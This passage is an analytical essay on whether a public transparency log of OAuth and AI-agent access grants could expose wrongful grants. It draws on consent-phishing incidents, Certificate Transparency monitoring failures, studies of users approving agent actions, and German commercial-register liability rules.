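Google's equivalent for Workspace customers records access requests and revocations, along with the application's name, type and scopes (*OAuth Token Audit Activity Events*). Since 2019 it has also recorded how applications use their tokens, so it is partly an action log (*New G Suite OAuth API activity reporting now available*, 2019). Google's *OAuth log events* now lists a field for whether a user approved an action performed with an AI agent, which is much finer-grained approval than a 90-day grant.

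A public log would be more complete than Microsoft's consent records, but not necessarily faster. It would keep every entry for every customer. How long Microsoft keeps an event depends on the customer's licence, and an organisation that hadn't turned on auditing before an attack can't recover the missing events. Microsoft's consent events take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear in search results, and a log run like Certificate Transparency could take just as long.

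A grant log could also bring together grants from different providers. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) describes a finance employee who connects an AI meeting summariser to a mailbox and later a productivity assistant to the company's shared drive. Another grant connects a third tool to the customer database. Each approval may look reasonable, but nobody has considered what an attacker could do with all three. If the mailbox, the drive and the database belong to different providers, each provider's log shows only one of the grants.

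### Midnight Blizzard

In the attack on Microsoft's corporate email, the attackers made the wrongful grants themselves, without needing to deceive anyone. Microsoft (2024) attributes the attack to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group guessed the password of an old test account without MFA, then took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the test application to give the new applications a role with access to mailboxes.

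Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* dates the targeting of email accounts from November 2023 to January 2024. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January, roughly six to ten weeks after it began. The decisive evidence was a record of actions rather than grants. Microsoft's investigators found the attack by reviewing how applications were using mailboxes, helped by audit logs and their knowledge of the group's methods.

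Yet the grants were conspicuous, because a new account had approved unfamiliar applications for access to corporate mailboxes. Microsoft's advice after the attack includes a ready-made alert for any application that receives this mailbox role, so the event appears in customers' logs. Microsoft presumably had the same event in its own logs, but nobody acted on it in time. A public log would have contained no more information. An outside reader might have noticed the entry, but couldn't easily have known whether Microsoft had meant to approve the application.

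The log might have been more useful before the attack, when someone reviewing old entries could have questioned the test application's elevated access. That access came from a real grant that nobody had withdrawn. Robbins (2024), in *Microsoft Breach*, thinks the attackers took over the application by adding a new credential to it, which would have let them use its existing grant without anyone approving a new one. The sample entry for the ceramics firm includes a hash of the agent's public key, so a new key would require a new entry. If the log identified agents only by name, it wouldn't show the takeover.

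### The Salesforce calls

Salesforce stores companies' customer records and lets outside programs, called connected apps, access them through OAuth. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes a campaign that began in October 2024. Criminals phoned employees, posed as IT support and persuaded them to approve a malicious connected app, often a modified copy of Salesforce's own tool for moving data in bulk.

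In every case that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) examined, the attackers manipulated people and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Particle News' *Voice phishing campaign uses fake Salesforce Data Loader*, an aggregator's summary, puts the number of targeted organisations at about 20, a rough figure that is probably too low for the whole campaign. In June 2025, the month Google's researchers published their warning, similar attackers copied business contact details from one of Google's own Salesforce databases before the company cut off their access.

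Discovery times varied widely. In one case, the attackers had copied only about 10% of the data when someone detected them and revoked their access. Other victims received extortion demands several months after the theft, and some may not have known about the theft until then.

A log entry could have shown the grant to someone who hadn't been on the phone. The employee thought the connected app was part of an IT repair, but the company's security staff might have wondered why an app called "My Ticket Portal" (a name the attackers sometimes used) could suddenly read the customer database. Salesforce could send them the same alert without a public log. Either way, the alert would have to arrive quickly, because the group started copying data as soon as it had access. From an alert a day later, the company would mostly have learned what it had lost, although that is still better than finding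 out from an extortion email.

Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends measures that would take effect sooner. It advises companies to let only a few trusted administrators approve connected apps, which makes a wrongful grant harder to obtain, and to block or flag large downloads. The download control works on actions, so it could also catch an attacker whose grant nobody had questioned.

### Device codes and an AI agent platform in 2026

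AI agents have made consent screens more common. The Hacker News argues that every new agent, productivity tool and browser extension asks for access, so people have learned to click through these screens as they do cookie banners. Its main example is EvilTokens, a phishing service that appeared in February 2026 and compromised more than 340 organisations using Microsoft 365 within five weeks. Victims entered a short code on a genuine Microsoft page, believing they were verifying a login. This gave the attacker a refresh token that could remain valid for weeks or months and gave access to their mail, files, calendar and contacts.

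Providers offer these codes for devices that are difficult to log in on in the ordinary way. The user approves a session running on another device, which in these attacks belongs to the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found a similar campaign in which the attackers used AI to help automate most of the process.

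An attack is hard to spot in a grant log when the attacker's session uses the identity of a common, genuine application, because the log entry names software that the victim and millions of others already use. The time and place of the login might look odd, but those details belong in a private sign-in log.

Attackers got into Vercel, a cloud hosting company, through an AI agent platform. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that its AI Office Suite, released in June 2025, let AI agents act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 Context.ai found and stopped an intrusion into its cloud systems, but the attackers had probably already stolen some users' OAuth tokens. They appear to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) says they then reached internal systems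 and some customers' credentials.

Whether the employee's grant was wrongful depends on who the principal was. The employee apparently meant to connect the agents. Vercel's settings allowed the grant, which exposed Vercel's data, but the company may never have decided to allow it. The attackers then used an existing token rather than obtaining a new grant, as did those who stole tokens for the Salesloft Drift chatbot in 2025. Vercel might have found the original approval in Workspace's audit log at any time before the theft, and a public log would have given it a second copy of the same record.

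The public copy would have been more useful after the theft. Vercel warned that the compromise could affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations, but it presumably had no list of them, so it published the application's identifier and asked Workspace administrators to check their own accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security then linked the identifier to Context through a deleted browser extension. With a public grant log, anyone could have searched for the identifier and contacted the affected organisations, although Google could have compiled the same list from its own records.

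However, the log couldn't have shown that a warning was necessary. Context knew about the intrusion in March but learned only in April, with Vercel's help, that tokens had probably been stolen. During those weeks, every log entry for Context's application would have looked the same as before.

### How much misuse needs a wrongful grant

These attacks show that a wrongful grant is a common and effective way into valuable accounts. They can't show what share of all serious misuse depends on a wrongful grant, because all of them are cases of OAuth abuse. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public measurement of how many existing grants are risky or unused. Microsoft's 99% figure covers the permissions attackers request, not how often they succeed.

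"Needs" is also too strong for some of the cases. The Salesforce callers sometimes asked employees directly for passwords and MFA codes. Midnight Blizzard started with a guessed password, and Trend Micro traces the Context intrusion to credential-stealing malware. If a log made wrongful grants riskier for attackers, some would probably rely more on these other methods. A weaker premise is more plausible, namely that attackers often use wrongful grants because they provide lasting access that victims have trouble noticing.

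### Patterns across victims

A website owner who finds a certificate she never requested knows that something is wrong. A deceived user has no such clue because she did click "accept", and the log entry therefore has a valid signature, her correct account number and the name of an application she remembers approving. If a monitor prompts her to confirm the grant, she may well say yes.

Defenders of a public log can reply that the same attacker usually deceives many people. A single grant to an unknown application looks ordinary, but ten thousand in an afternoon stand out, and each victim's private log contains only one of them. The 2017 Google Docs worm is a good test of this reply because it left about as clear a pattern as any attack could.

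In May 2017 an attacker registered an application with Google under the name "Google Docs". Victims received what looked like an invitation to a shared document, and the application asked for permission to read and write their email. Once a victim approved, the application sent the same invitation to the victim's contacts. Google (2017) ended the campaign within an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of users, which could mean about a million people. Google also said, in a statement reproduced by Fordham University (2017), that the campaign had used contact information but exposed no other data.

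A shared log would have contained a huge number of grants to one new application. But Google had issued them all and already had the complete record. Gizmodo cites members of Google's security team as saying that the company removed the application about 30 minutes after someone reported the attack. A log that allowed 24 hours to publish each grant might not have shown any of them by then.

An instant log could in principle have helped, because most of a worm's victims are hit near the end of its spread. If approvals of this one had grown from one to a million in an hour, doubling at a steady rate, they would have doubled about 20 times, or once every three minutes, and three-quarters of them would have come in the last six minutes. The real growth was surely less regular, and not everyone affected necessarily approved the application, but an alarm even ten minutes earlier might have spared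 many people. The alarm would still have had to reach Google, because only Google could disable the application for everyone. Google could also have gained those ten minutes by analysing its own records faster.

The application's name was a better clue than the number of victims, because an application called "Google Docs" that didn't belong to Google was suspicious from its first grant. A popular new AI agent might legitimately gain a million users in a few days, so a monitor that raised an alarm about every sudden rise in grants would raise many false alarms about successful product launches.

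Attackers can also avoid leaving either clue. In the Salesforce campaign, they published the malicious app under different names or branding, and registered their apps first through trial accounts and later through compromised accounts at unrelated organisations. A shared log of the attacks might therefore contain a few dozen entries with different names and publishers, spread over many months. Each app might have only one customer, but that wouldn't distinguish it from the tools that companies build for themselves.

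Providers already look for patterns across their customers. When Microsoft disables a malicious application, it emails an administrator at each organisation where someone had already approved it. It can also send a consent request that looks risky to an administrator instead of letting the user approve it, whereas a log records a grant only after approval. A provider can therefore detect a pattern of attacks made through its own platform without a shared log. For these attacks, a public log would mainly let outsiders find campaigns that the provider had missed or kept quiet about.

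The reply is stronger when an attacker uses several providers. The consent attacks in the FBI's 2026 notice can lead victims to a Microsoft or a Google login page, and neither company can see the grants the other has issued. A shared log could contain both sets. Because each provider assigns its own application identifiers, a monitor would need to connect the grants through other details, such as the publisher's name, the web address to which users return after consenting, and the age of that address's domain. Microsoft already tells investigators to check such details, but the sample entry for the ceramics firm has no fields for them. Adding those fields would help link an attacker's grants across providers, at least until the attacker registered a new domain for each victim.

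## Who would read the log

A wrongful grant can sit in a public log for months if nobody reads the entry. Suppose one of the bank's forty issuers creates a grant in the ceramics firm's name for an agent the firm has never heard of, with a limit of €5,000 per payment. Before the log can protect the firm, the entry has to become visible, a monitor has to find it and send an alert, and a person or program has to judge that the grant is wrongful. Then someone has to revoke the grant or persuade the bank to refuse it. The agent can keep making payments until all four steps are done.

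A log can also leave out an entry it promised to include. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes an "omission attack", in which a log signs a receipt for a certificate but never adds the certificate to its tree. Browsers accept the receipt, but monitors can't find the certificate in the log. To expose the omission, someone who holds the receipt has to ask the log for the missing entry. For users who have opted in, Chrome sends receipts to a monitor at Google, which makes this check. Treitz concludes from a formal analysis that Certificate Transparency can identify the guilty party only if the log is honest, and that Chrome's audits can remove this assumption. In a grant log, the banks and shops that receive credentials would have to send in the receipts.

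### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs Certificate Transparency logs and a monitor that alerts its customers to new certificates. It also runs the public DNS service at 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve false certificates for that service. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains how the company missed them, even though all twelve were in public logs.

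The certificates looked odd because they named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and listed 1.1.1.1 beside names such as test1.hr and testssl.finatest.hr, most of which nobody had registered. Fina revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them, and four more after 19 to 42 days. The other three were still valid in September 2025, one of them since May.

Fina told iTnews that its staff had entered the wrong IP address during internal testing and that it had destroyed the private keys (*Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*). Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence of misuse. An attacker would have needed a private key, the ability to intercept traffic between the victim and 1.1.1.1, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not.

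Someone warned about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its vulnerability programme and misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team at 10:59 UTC on 3 September. Cloudflare replied within 34 minutes and asked Fina to revoke the certificates less than an hour after that. Fina finished revoking them the next morning, almost 20 hours after the mailing-list message and more than 18 months after it issued the first certificate.

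Cloudflare lists three failures of its own:

- Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses.
- It had not built enough filtering for the alerts it would have received, and it had too many names and certificates to review by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

The entries were visible throughout, so the failures were in alerting and judgement. A bug caused the missing alerts for IP addresses, but the other two failures happened because people had too little attention to spare. Cloudflare left alerts off because nobody could have dealt with them all.

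The log was still useful. Outsiders found the certificates in it, and Cloudflare's staff used crt.sh, a public search tool, to trace the rest. But Cloudflare calls the detection lucky, because Fina had logged the certificates even though most DNS software accepts unlogged ones. If banks accepted unlogged grants, the ceramics firm would also have to rely on luck.

### Monitors that miss entries

Few principals could read a large log themselves. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that even the smallest adequate set of certificate logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 GB, a day. Most website owners therefore rely on a third-party monitor.

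Li and colleagues searched five such monitors for the certificates of 6,000 websites. No complete list existed to check against, so they pooled the five sets of results and counted the certificates missing from each. For the 1,000 most popular sites, the best monitor lacked 12.6% of the certificates and the worst lacked 52.3%. For less popular sites, the best monitors lacked 1% or less. In a separate test with 102 new certificates, Facebook's monitor took more than four weeks to return them all.

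These figures may be too high. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list how to deal with the problem, Andrew Ayer, who founded the monitoring company SSLMate, disputed that it existed. The researchers had reported that SSLMate lacked 47.1% of certificates for the most popular sites. Ayer said they had read only the first page of SSLMate's results, counted certificates that browsers wouldn't accept, and counted precertificates as missing when SSLMate had returned the matching final certificates. He says they could never show him one valid certificate that was missing. Ayer has a business to defend, but his objections are specific, and errors in matching precertificates could have distorted the figures for the other monitors too.

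Later work found faults that don't depend on those percentages. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, built "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors and investigate any differences. In a 52-day trial in early 2020 and some follow-up experiments, they found 14 potential design or implementation problems in six monitors. Entrust's monitor, for example, was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" that a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have found, even though browsers treat the two names as the same.

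Grant entries would be easier to disguise than domain names. Domain names follow strict rules, but the drafts of 2026 mostly lack a common vocabulary for scopes, so an attacker could describe a €5,000 payment limit in words that a monitor's search doesn't recognise. Comparing several monitors would help only if they didn't all miss the same entries.

### What people remember approving

Someone who receives an alert has to know whether the grant is genuine. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how well people know their own grants. They surveyed 432 Google users, then used a browser extension in a follow-up with 214 of them to show them the applications connected to their accounts. Among those who returned, 143 had at least one third-party application with access to their data, and the median was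 three.

Among those 143 people, 56% said they rarely reviewed which applications had access, and 24% said they never did. A third couldn't recall authorising at least one of the applications the researchers showed them, and 43% wanted to remove at least one. Of the people who later returned, 95 had said in the first survey that they hadn't granted such access or weren't sure, but 52 of those 95 had granted it.

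The sample was younger than the general population, and people tend to exaggerate their good habits, so actual review may be even rarer. An alert on the day of a grant would be easier to answer than a question months later. But people with several applications recalled the newest one only 74% of the time, so some owners would probably report their own grants as attacks.

Reminders might help, since 95% of participants wanted one at least once a year after seeing their lists. About half also agreed that applications should ask for approval every time they accessed the account, but that would be impractical for an agent that makes 400 tool calls a day.

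### Approving an agent's requests

Research on permissions for AI agents has mostly examined decisions about actions rather than reviews of past grants. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

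People who judged every action approved 40.3% of the seven unrequested ones. Those with standing rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that their rules referred back to them. Some of these approvals may be reasonable, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the figures are 32% and 61%. The groups aren't perfectly comparable because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it again. Still, both groups saw a plain description of each action and often approved things nobody had asked the agent to do.

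Developers also tire of approving agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and users' files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, finds that how closely people watch an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, how much time they have, and how tired they are.

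These results favour asking owners about grants rather than actions, because an owner who receives two alerts a month can think about each one. They don't show that she would judge the alerts correctly.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

A large principal can't read every entry, so it needs a filter. Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 legitimate grants to agents a month, and attackers obtain one wrongful grant. A filter that always flags the wrongful grant but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones would raise about 100 false alarms and one real alarm each month, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

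More generally, if there are *N* legitimate grants and *W* wrongful ones, and the filter flags a share *f* of the legitimate grants and a share *d* of the wrongful ones, then

share of alarms that are real = *Wd* / (*Wd* + *Nf*)

In this example, the fraction of alarms that are real is 1 / (1 + 100). Improving *d* can't help much, because the filter already catches every wrongful grant. To get one false alarm for each real one, the company would have to cut *f* from 1% to 0.01%. Even 1% is probably optimistic for consent phishing, since malicious applications request many of the same permissions as useful assistants.

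If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, the 101 alarms take about 17 hours a month. A big company can spare that time, though the analyst may become careless after the first fifty. If the 10,000 grants instead belong to 5,000 small firms that make two each, the false alarms go to about 100 different owners, most of whom can answer from memory in a few seconds. But each owner still learns that alarms are almost always false, and the one with the real alarm has no reason to treat it differently.

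### Matching entries against requests

Cloudflare's customers had the same trouble with certificate alerts. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, report that the company's monitor covers more than 650,000 customer domains. Cloudflare itself obtains certificates for many of those domains and renews them up to six times a year, and every renewal used to trigger an email. One customer who turned the service off wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

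In September 2026 Cloudflare began to suppress alerts for certificates it had ordered itself. The system works like this:

1. Before ordering a certificate, Cloudflare creates a new key pair and records a hash of the public key.
2. The certificate authority logs a precertificate and later the final certificate, both containing that key.
3. The monitor finds an entry, hashes the key in it and looks for the hash in Cloudflare's records.
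4. If the hash is there, the monitor sends no email. Otherwise it alerts the customer.

The monitor already had a fingerprint for each certificate, but the ordering system couldn't calculate it until the final certificate arrived, and by then the precertificate could already have triggered an alert. The public key is available from the start. Yang and Nakarikanti don't report how many alerts the change removed. Assuming Fina had created its own keys, the change wouldn't have suppressed an alert about its certificates, but the monitor would first have had to recognise 1.1.1.1 as an address to watch.

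A principal could similarly record each grant before requesting it and have a monitor report only log entries that don't match those records. The monitor would have to compare the services, scope and dates as well as the public key. A false website certificate is useless without the matching private key, but a false grant could name the firm's real purchasing agent and raise its limit from €500 to €5,000.

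How much this helps depends on how complete the list is. For the company with 10,000 legitimate grants, assuming that the wrongful grant isn't on the list and that the filter always flags it, the results are:

| Method | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| List containing 95% of legitimate grants | 500 | 1 in 501 |
| List containing 99.9% of legitimate grants | 10 | 1 in 11 |
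| 95% list, then the filter on unmatched grants | 5 | 1 in 6 |

An incomplete list can be worse than no list if every unmatched grant raises an alarm. Cloudflare's records are nearly complete because one automated system orders all the certificates the company manages. Cloudflare still sends alerts about certificates that use keys its customers created, because it has no record of those keys. Staff who connect agents to their work accounts on their own, as happened at Vercel, would create many unmatched grants.

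### When the list is wrong

A deceived principal can put the wrongful grant on the list herself. If her software records a request whenever she clicks "approve", the malicious "Supplier Catalogue" application will match that request and the monitor will raise no alert. Checking grants against the list can catch this only if the list reflects a separate decision. For example, a company might require its security staff to register each agent before anyone connects it. An employee talking to a fake IT technician could still approve "My Ticket Portal", but the grant would match nothing on the list.

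An attacker may also be able to edit the list. Midnight Blizzard created a user account inside Microsoft to approve its own applications, and an intruder with that much control could probably have added matching requests to the list. Cloudflare's arrangement has a related weakness, because Cloudflare both orders the certificates and decides which alerts to suppress. Someone who broke into its ordering system could order a certificate and have the key recorded as legitimate. Keeping the list on a separate system, with a separate login, would make these attacks harder.

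Individuals may find it hardest to keep the list at all. In Yan's experiment, participants could settle future decisions with "allow" or "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. People who would rather decide each case as it arises are unlikely to write down every grant beforehand.

### From an alarm to a revocation

The ceramics firm could withdraw a bad grant from its own issuer with a few clicks. If an unfamiliar issuer made the grant, the firm would have no account there and would have to ask the issuer to revoke it, like a website owner with a bad certificate. A monitor couldn't revoke the grant either. Solomon notes in *Introducing Certificate Transparency Monitoring* that Cloudflare can't revoke the certificates it sends alerts about.

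A service can act sooner than an issuer. In the Fina case, Microsoft began blocking the certificates almost nine hours before Fina had revoked them all. The bank could likewise refuse the unknown agent's credential as soon as the firm complained. It would need to confirm that the complaint came from the firm, or a competitor could get the firm's real agents blocked with false reports.

### Having someone else watch

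A paid monitor could take over some of this work. In the thread that Kimura started, Matt Palmer suggested that customers rely on their contract with the monitor. If the monitor promises a complete set of certificates and misses one, the customer may have a claim against it. This gives the monitor a reason to find every entry and deliver every alert, but it still wouldn't know enough to judge them. Solomon considers certificate owners the best people to audit their own certificates.

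Software could assess more of the entries automatically. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a survey of 205 people about hypothetical requests for data, and a preliminary model that predicts their decisions. Such a model could identify grants that a principal would normally refuse. It would be less useful against deception, because it predicts what the person would approve, and the victim of a consent attack did approve the grant. A messaging app can automatically check a user's published key against the one it created, but agent software has no comparable way to check whether its owner understood a consent screen.

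Letting the software revoke grants would save time, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it would disconnect about 100 legitimate agents a month in the large company. It could instead block only large payments and bulk downloads until someone answers. The service would have to enforce that restriction, but it wouldn't need to publish the agent's actions.

Employers are well placed to watch grants made in the company's name. They know which agents they have bought and can keep the list of requests on a system that ordinary staff can't change. They are poorly placed to watch an employee's personal grants, which the employee may not want them to see. Banks could watch on behalf of customers like the ceramics firm, and they have a reason to do so if they must refund fraudulent payments. But a bank already sees any credential that an agent presents to it, and could check with the owner before a new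 agent's first payment without reading a log. The log would help the bank mainly by showing suspicious grants before the agent used them, or grants made at other services.

### Deterrence when few people watch

Even if only a few principals read their entries, the risk of discovery might deter an attacker who can't tell which ones do. Suppose 2% of firms watch reliably. If an issuer makes a wrongful grant for one firm chosen at random, the chance that the firm notices is 2%. If it does this for 100 firms, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Firms that never look also benefit, because one discovery gives others reason to review the issuer's other grants.

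This works best against an issuer with a business to lose, as Symantec had. A criminal who registers a new application for each victim loses only that application when someone notices it. Attackers can also reduce the risk of being noticed by choosing firms about the size of the ceramics business, since large companies are more likely to pay for monitoring. The law can give small firms a stronger reason to look by making an entry in a public register count against people who never read it.

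## Registers of powers of attorney and authorized signatories

Germany's commercial register records who may sign contracts for a business, but not the contracts they sign. It has existed in its present form since 1861 and has been fully digital since 2007, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Unlike a Certificate Transparency log, it has legal rules for who bears the loss when an entry is missing, wrong or unread.

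### The Prokura

The *Prokura* is the widest authority in the register. Under section 49 of the German Commercial Code, its holder may carry out every kind of transaction involved in running "a" commercial business, which means any commercial business, not just the firm's own. Beck (2016), in *Zur Funktionsweise der Prokura als handelsrechtliche Vollmacht*, gives the example of a signatory at a butcher's firm who orders 100 lawnmowers. The firm has to honour the order because some businesses do need lawnmowers.

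The statute also sets the exceptions. A signatory needs extra permission to sell or mortgage the firm's land, and cannot close the business or change its registered purpose. The authority doesn't cover the owner's private affairs either. In another of Beck's examples, a signatory collects the owner's child from kindergarten and signs a contract for all-day care, but the contract doesn't bind the owner.

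An owner can privately set narrower limits for a signatory, but these don't affect outsiders. *Authorizations in Germany*, a guide from the Hamburg Chamber of Commerce (IHK), describes an employee who sells goods even though a private agreement only allows him to buy them. The sale binds the owner, who may have a claim against the employee. Beck explains that this rule protects the other party, who doesn't have to investigate the signatory's authority before each deal.

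A register entry can therefore be very short. It names the signatory and notes any of a few permitted variations, such as a requirement that two people sign together or a restriction to one branch. The owner applies for the entry through a notary. The Prokura is valid before the entry appears, but the owner must register both its start and its end.

### A signatory dismissed on 1 March

*Anschauungsfälle zur Publizität des Handelsregisters (§ 15 HGB)*, a set of teaching cases by Bezzenberger, includes one in which the register is out of date. A drinks wholesaler withdraws a signatory's Prokura on 1 March. The next day, the former signatory sells 50 crates of juice to an innkeeper in the wholesaler's name. The withdrawal is entered in the register on 20 March and published on 22 March.

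The signatory had no authority on 2 March, but under section 15(1) of the Commercial Code, the wholesaler can't rely on an unregistered withdrawal of authority against someone who didn't know about it. The innkeeper can therefore demand the juice at the agreed price. Because the rule protects only him, he can instead rely on the signatory's lack of authority and refuse to pay if he no longer wants the juice. The wholesaler could still make the contract binding by approving it, but the innkeeper may withdraw from it until then.

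If the withdrawal had been registered and published by 1 March, the innkeeper could still win by proving that he neither knew nor should have known of it, because Section 15(2) gives outsiders 15 days' grace after publication. Bezzenberger notes that a business person will rarely manage to prove this, since people in business are legally expected to consult the register. The innkeeper would probably have to seek compensation from the former signatory.

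| Withdrawal in the register | What the innkeeper knew | Can he demand the juice? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nothing | Yes |
| Missing | That the Prokura had ended | No |
| Public for 15 days or less | Nothing, and he had no reason to know | Yes, if he can prove it |
| Public for 15 days or less | Nothing, but he should have checked | No |
| Public for longer | Anything or nothing | No |

An owner can't avoid the rule by never registering the Prokura. Bezzenberger also considers this case, in which the wholesaler still has to deliver because section 15(1) protects an outsider's trust that nothing has changed. The innkeeper might have learned about the Prokura from an earlier deal.

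### Who pays for a missing entry

The owner bears most of the risk of a delay until the withdrawal is public, after which it falls mainly on outsiders who don't check the register. Owners therefore have a reason to report changes quickly, and IHK Frankfurt am Main's *Entry in the commercial register* warns of "considerable detriments" if the register is out of date. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/25* (2025), a law on digital tools for companies, similarly says that accuracy is in a company's own interest because third parties can rely on the information.

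A technical log alone gives nobody this incentive. Suppose the ceramics firm stops using its purchasing agent on 12 November, but the owner forgets to revoke the grant. A week later, someone who has taken control of the agent pays a false invoice for €480. The log shows a valid grant, but that doesn't determine whether the firm or the bank bears the loss. The owner has little financial reason to remember revocations if the bank always refunds such payments, and the bank has little reason to check for a revocation if the firm always bears the loss, even after revoking the grant.

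Under a rule modelled on section 15, the firm would bear the loss until the revocation is in the log, and the bank would bear it afterwards. The grace period would have to be much shorter than 15 days, because an agent making 400 tool calls a day could make 6,000 in that time. It could match the time that services need to fetch new revocations. Section 15 covers only facts that belong in the commercial register, so a grant log would need new legislation or a contract with the same effect. For example, a card network could put the rule in its terms for banks and shops.

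The incentive comes from the liability rule, though, and doesn't always need a public register. Once a customer reports a bank card stolen, the bank generally bears the later losses, even though nobody publishes the report. This works because the customer knows whom to tell. The *Handlungsvollmacht*, a lesser commercial authority in German law, isn't entered in the register either. The IHK advises owners who revoke one to notify the people they had told about it.

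The ceramics firm's grant names only a mail provider and a bank, so the owner could notify both directly. A public register is more useful when a principal can't know who might rely on the grant. For example, an agent allowed to buy from any online shop could present its credential to a shop the principal has never heard of.

### Entries nobody requested

The register can also contain false entries. In another of Bezzenberger's cases, an owner applies to register one signatory but the register names someone else. That person sells goods in the owner's name, and the owner has to deliver them. Part of the justification is that the owner failed to check the published entry, so German law gives principals a reason to read the register as well as update it.

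Lawyers disagree about whether a false entry binds an owner who never applied for one. The prevailing view is that it doesn't, because he did nothing to cause it. Others read the statute literally and would hold him to it. Bezzenberger adds that, under general principles, such an owner might be liable for failing to monitor his own entries and object to mistakes.

The ceramics firm would be in this position if one of the bank's forty issuers logged a grant the firm had never requested. The prevailing German view would protect the firm. The stricter view would give the firm a strong reason to pay for a monitor, but could ruin a small business whose owner didn't know the log existed.

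I think the prevailing view is the better model for a grant log. An application to the German register goes through a notary and a court, which gives some reason to expect entries to be correct. The EU directive likewise calls for a preventive check by an administrative body, a court or a notary in every member state. A log that accepts any entry with a recognised issuer's signature has no such check, so it would be unfair to treat its entries as equally reliable.

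### Personal powers of attorney

Registers of personal powers are less open. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney lets someone appoint others to manage their money, or to make decisions about their health and care if they lose mental capacity. The attorneys can't use it until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it, after a waiting period in which certain people may object. Nobody can browse the register, but anyone can ask the Office to search it for a particular person. The reply names the attorneys but doesn't include the document. An attorney can give a bank an access code to view a summary of the power online.

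Germany's central register of precautionary powers, the *Zentrales Vorsorgeregister*, is closed to the public. Courts consult it before appointing a guardian, and since 2023 treating doctors have also had access. It shows that a power exists and whom to contact. Registration is voluntary and doesn't affect a power's validity, so the register can't shift losses as section 15 does.

It makes sense for registers of company signatories to be more open than registers of personal powers of attorney. A company's signatory deals with strangers who need to know whether a contract will bind the company, and an entry reveals little more than the company's trust in a certain manager. Someone using a personal power usually deals with a few banks, doctors and care homes, which can ask to see it. A public list would help fraudsters find people who may be old or ill and learn which relative controls their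 savings.

Agent grants probably divide in a similar way. Publishing that a ceramics firm has a purchasing agent is fairly harmless, but a person who lets an agent book medical appointments may reasonably want to keep that grant private. A register searchable only by name, like the English one, would still let her look for grants made in her name, but outside researchers couldn't use it to find one malicious agent across thousands of principals.

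### Digital powers of attorney in the European Union

Directive (EU) 2025/25 creates a digital EU power of attorney. It is in force, but member states have until July 2027 to turn it into national law. According to a European Parliament summary, the power of attorney is for setting up companies in another member state, registering or closing branches there, and carrying out cross-border conversions, mergers and divisions.

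The European Digital Power of Attorney is much narrower than the Prokura. In a critical essay of the same name on Oxford University's law blog, Alfaro Águila-Real stresses that it is neither a general power for everyday business nor a public database of representatives. He expects the typical small company never to use it. Someone will still have to check that the issuer had authority, that the power covers the transaction and that nobody has revoked it.

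The proposed European Business Wallet could matter more for everyday business. It would let companies prove their identity, exchange official documents and delegate legal authority to representatives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 9 June 2026, before the Parliament had one, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities*. EU leaders wanted a final agreement by the end of 2026.

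The wallet might not replace national registers. Member states commenting in the Council of the European Union's *European Business Wallets* (2026) insist that business registers must remain the authentic source of company information. A wallet could then carry proof of a representative's authority, which others would still check in the register.

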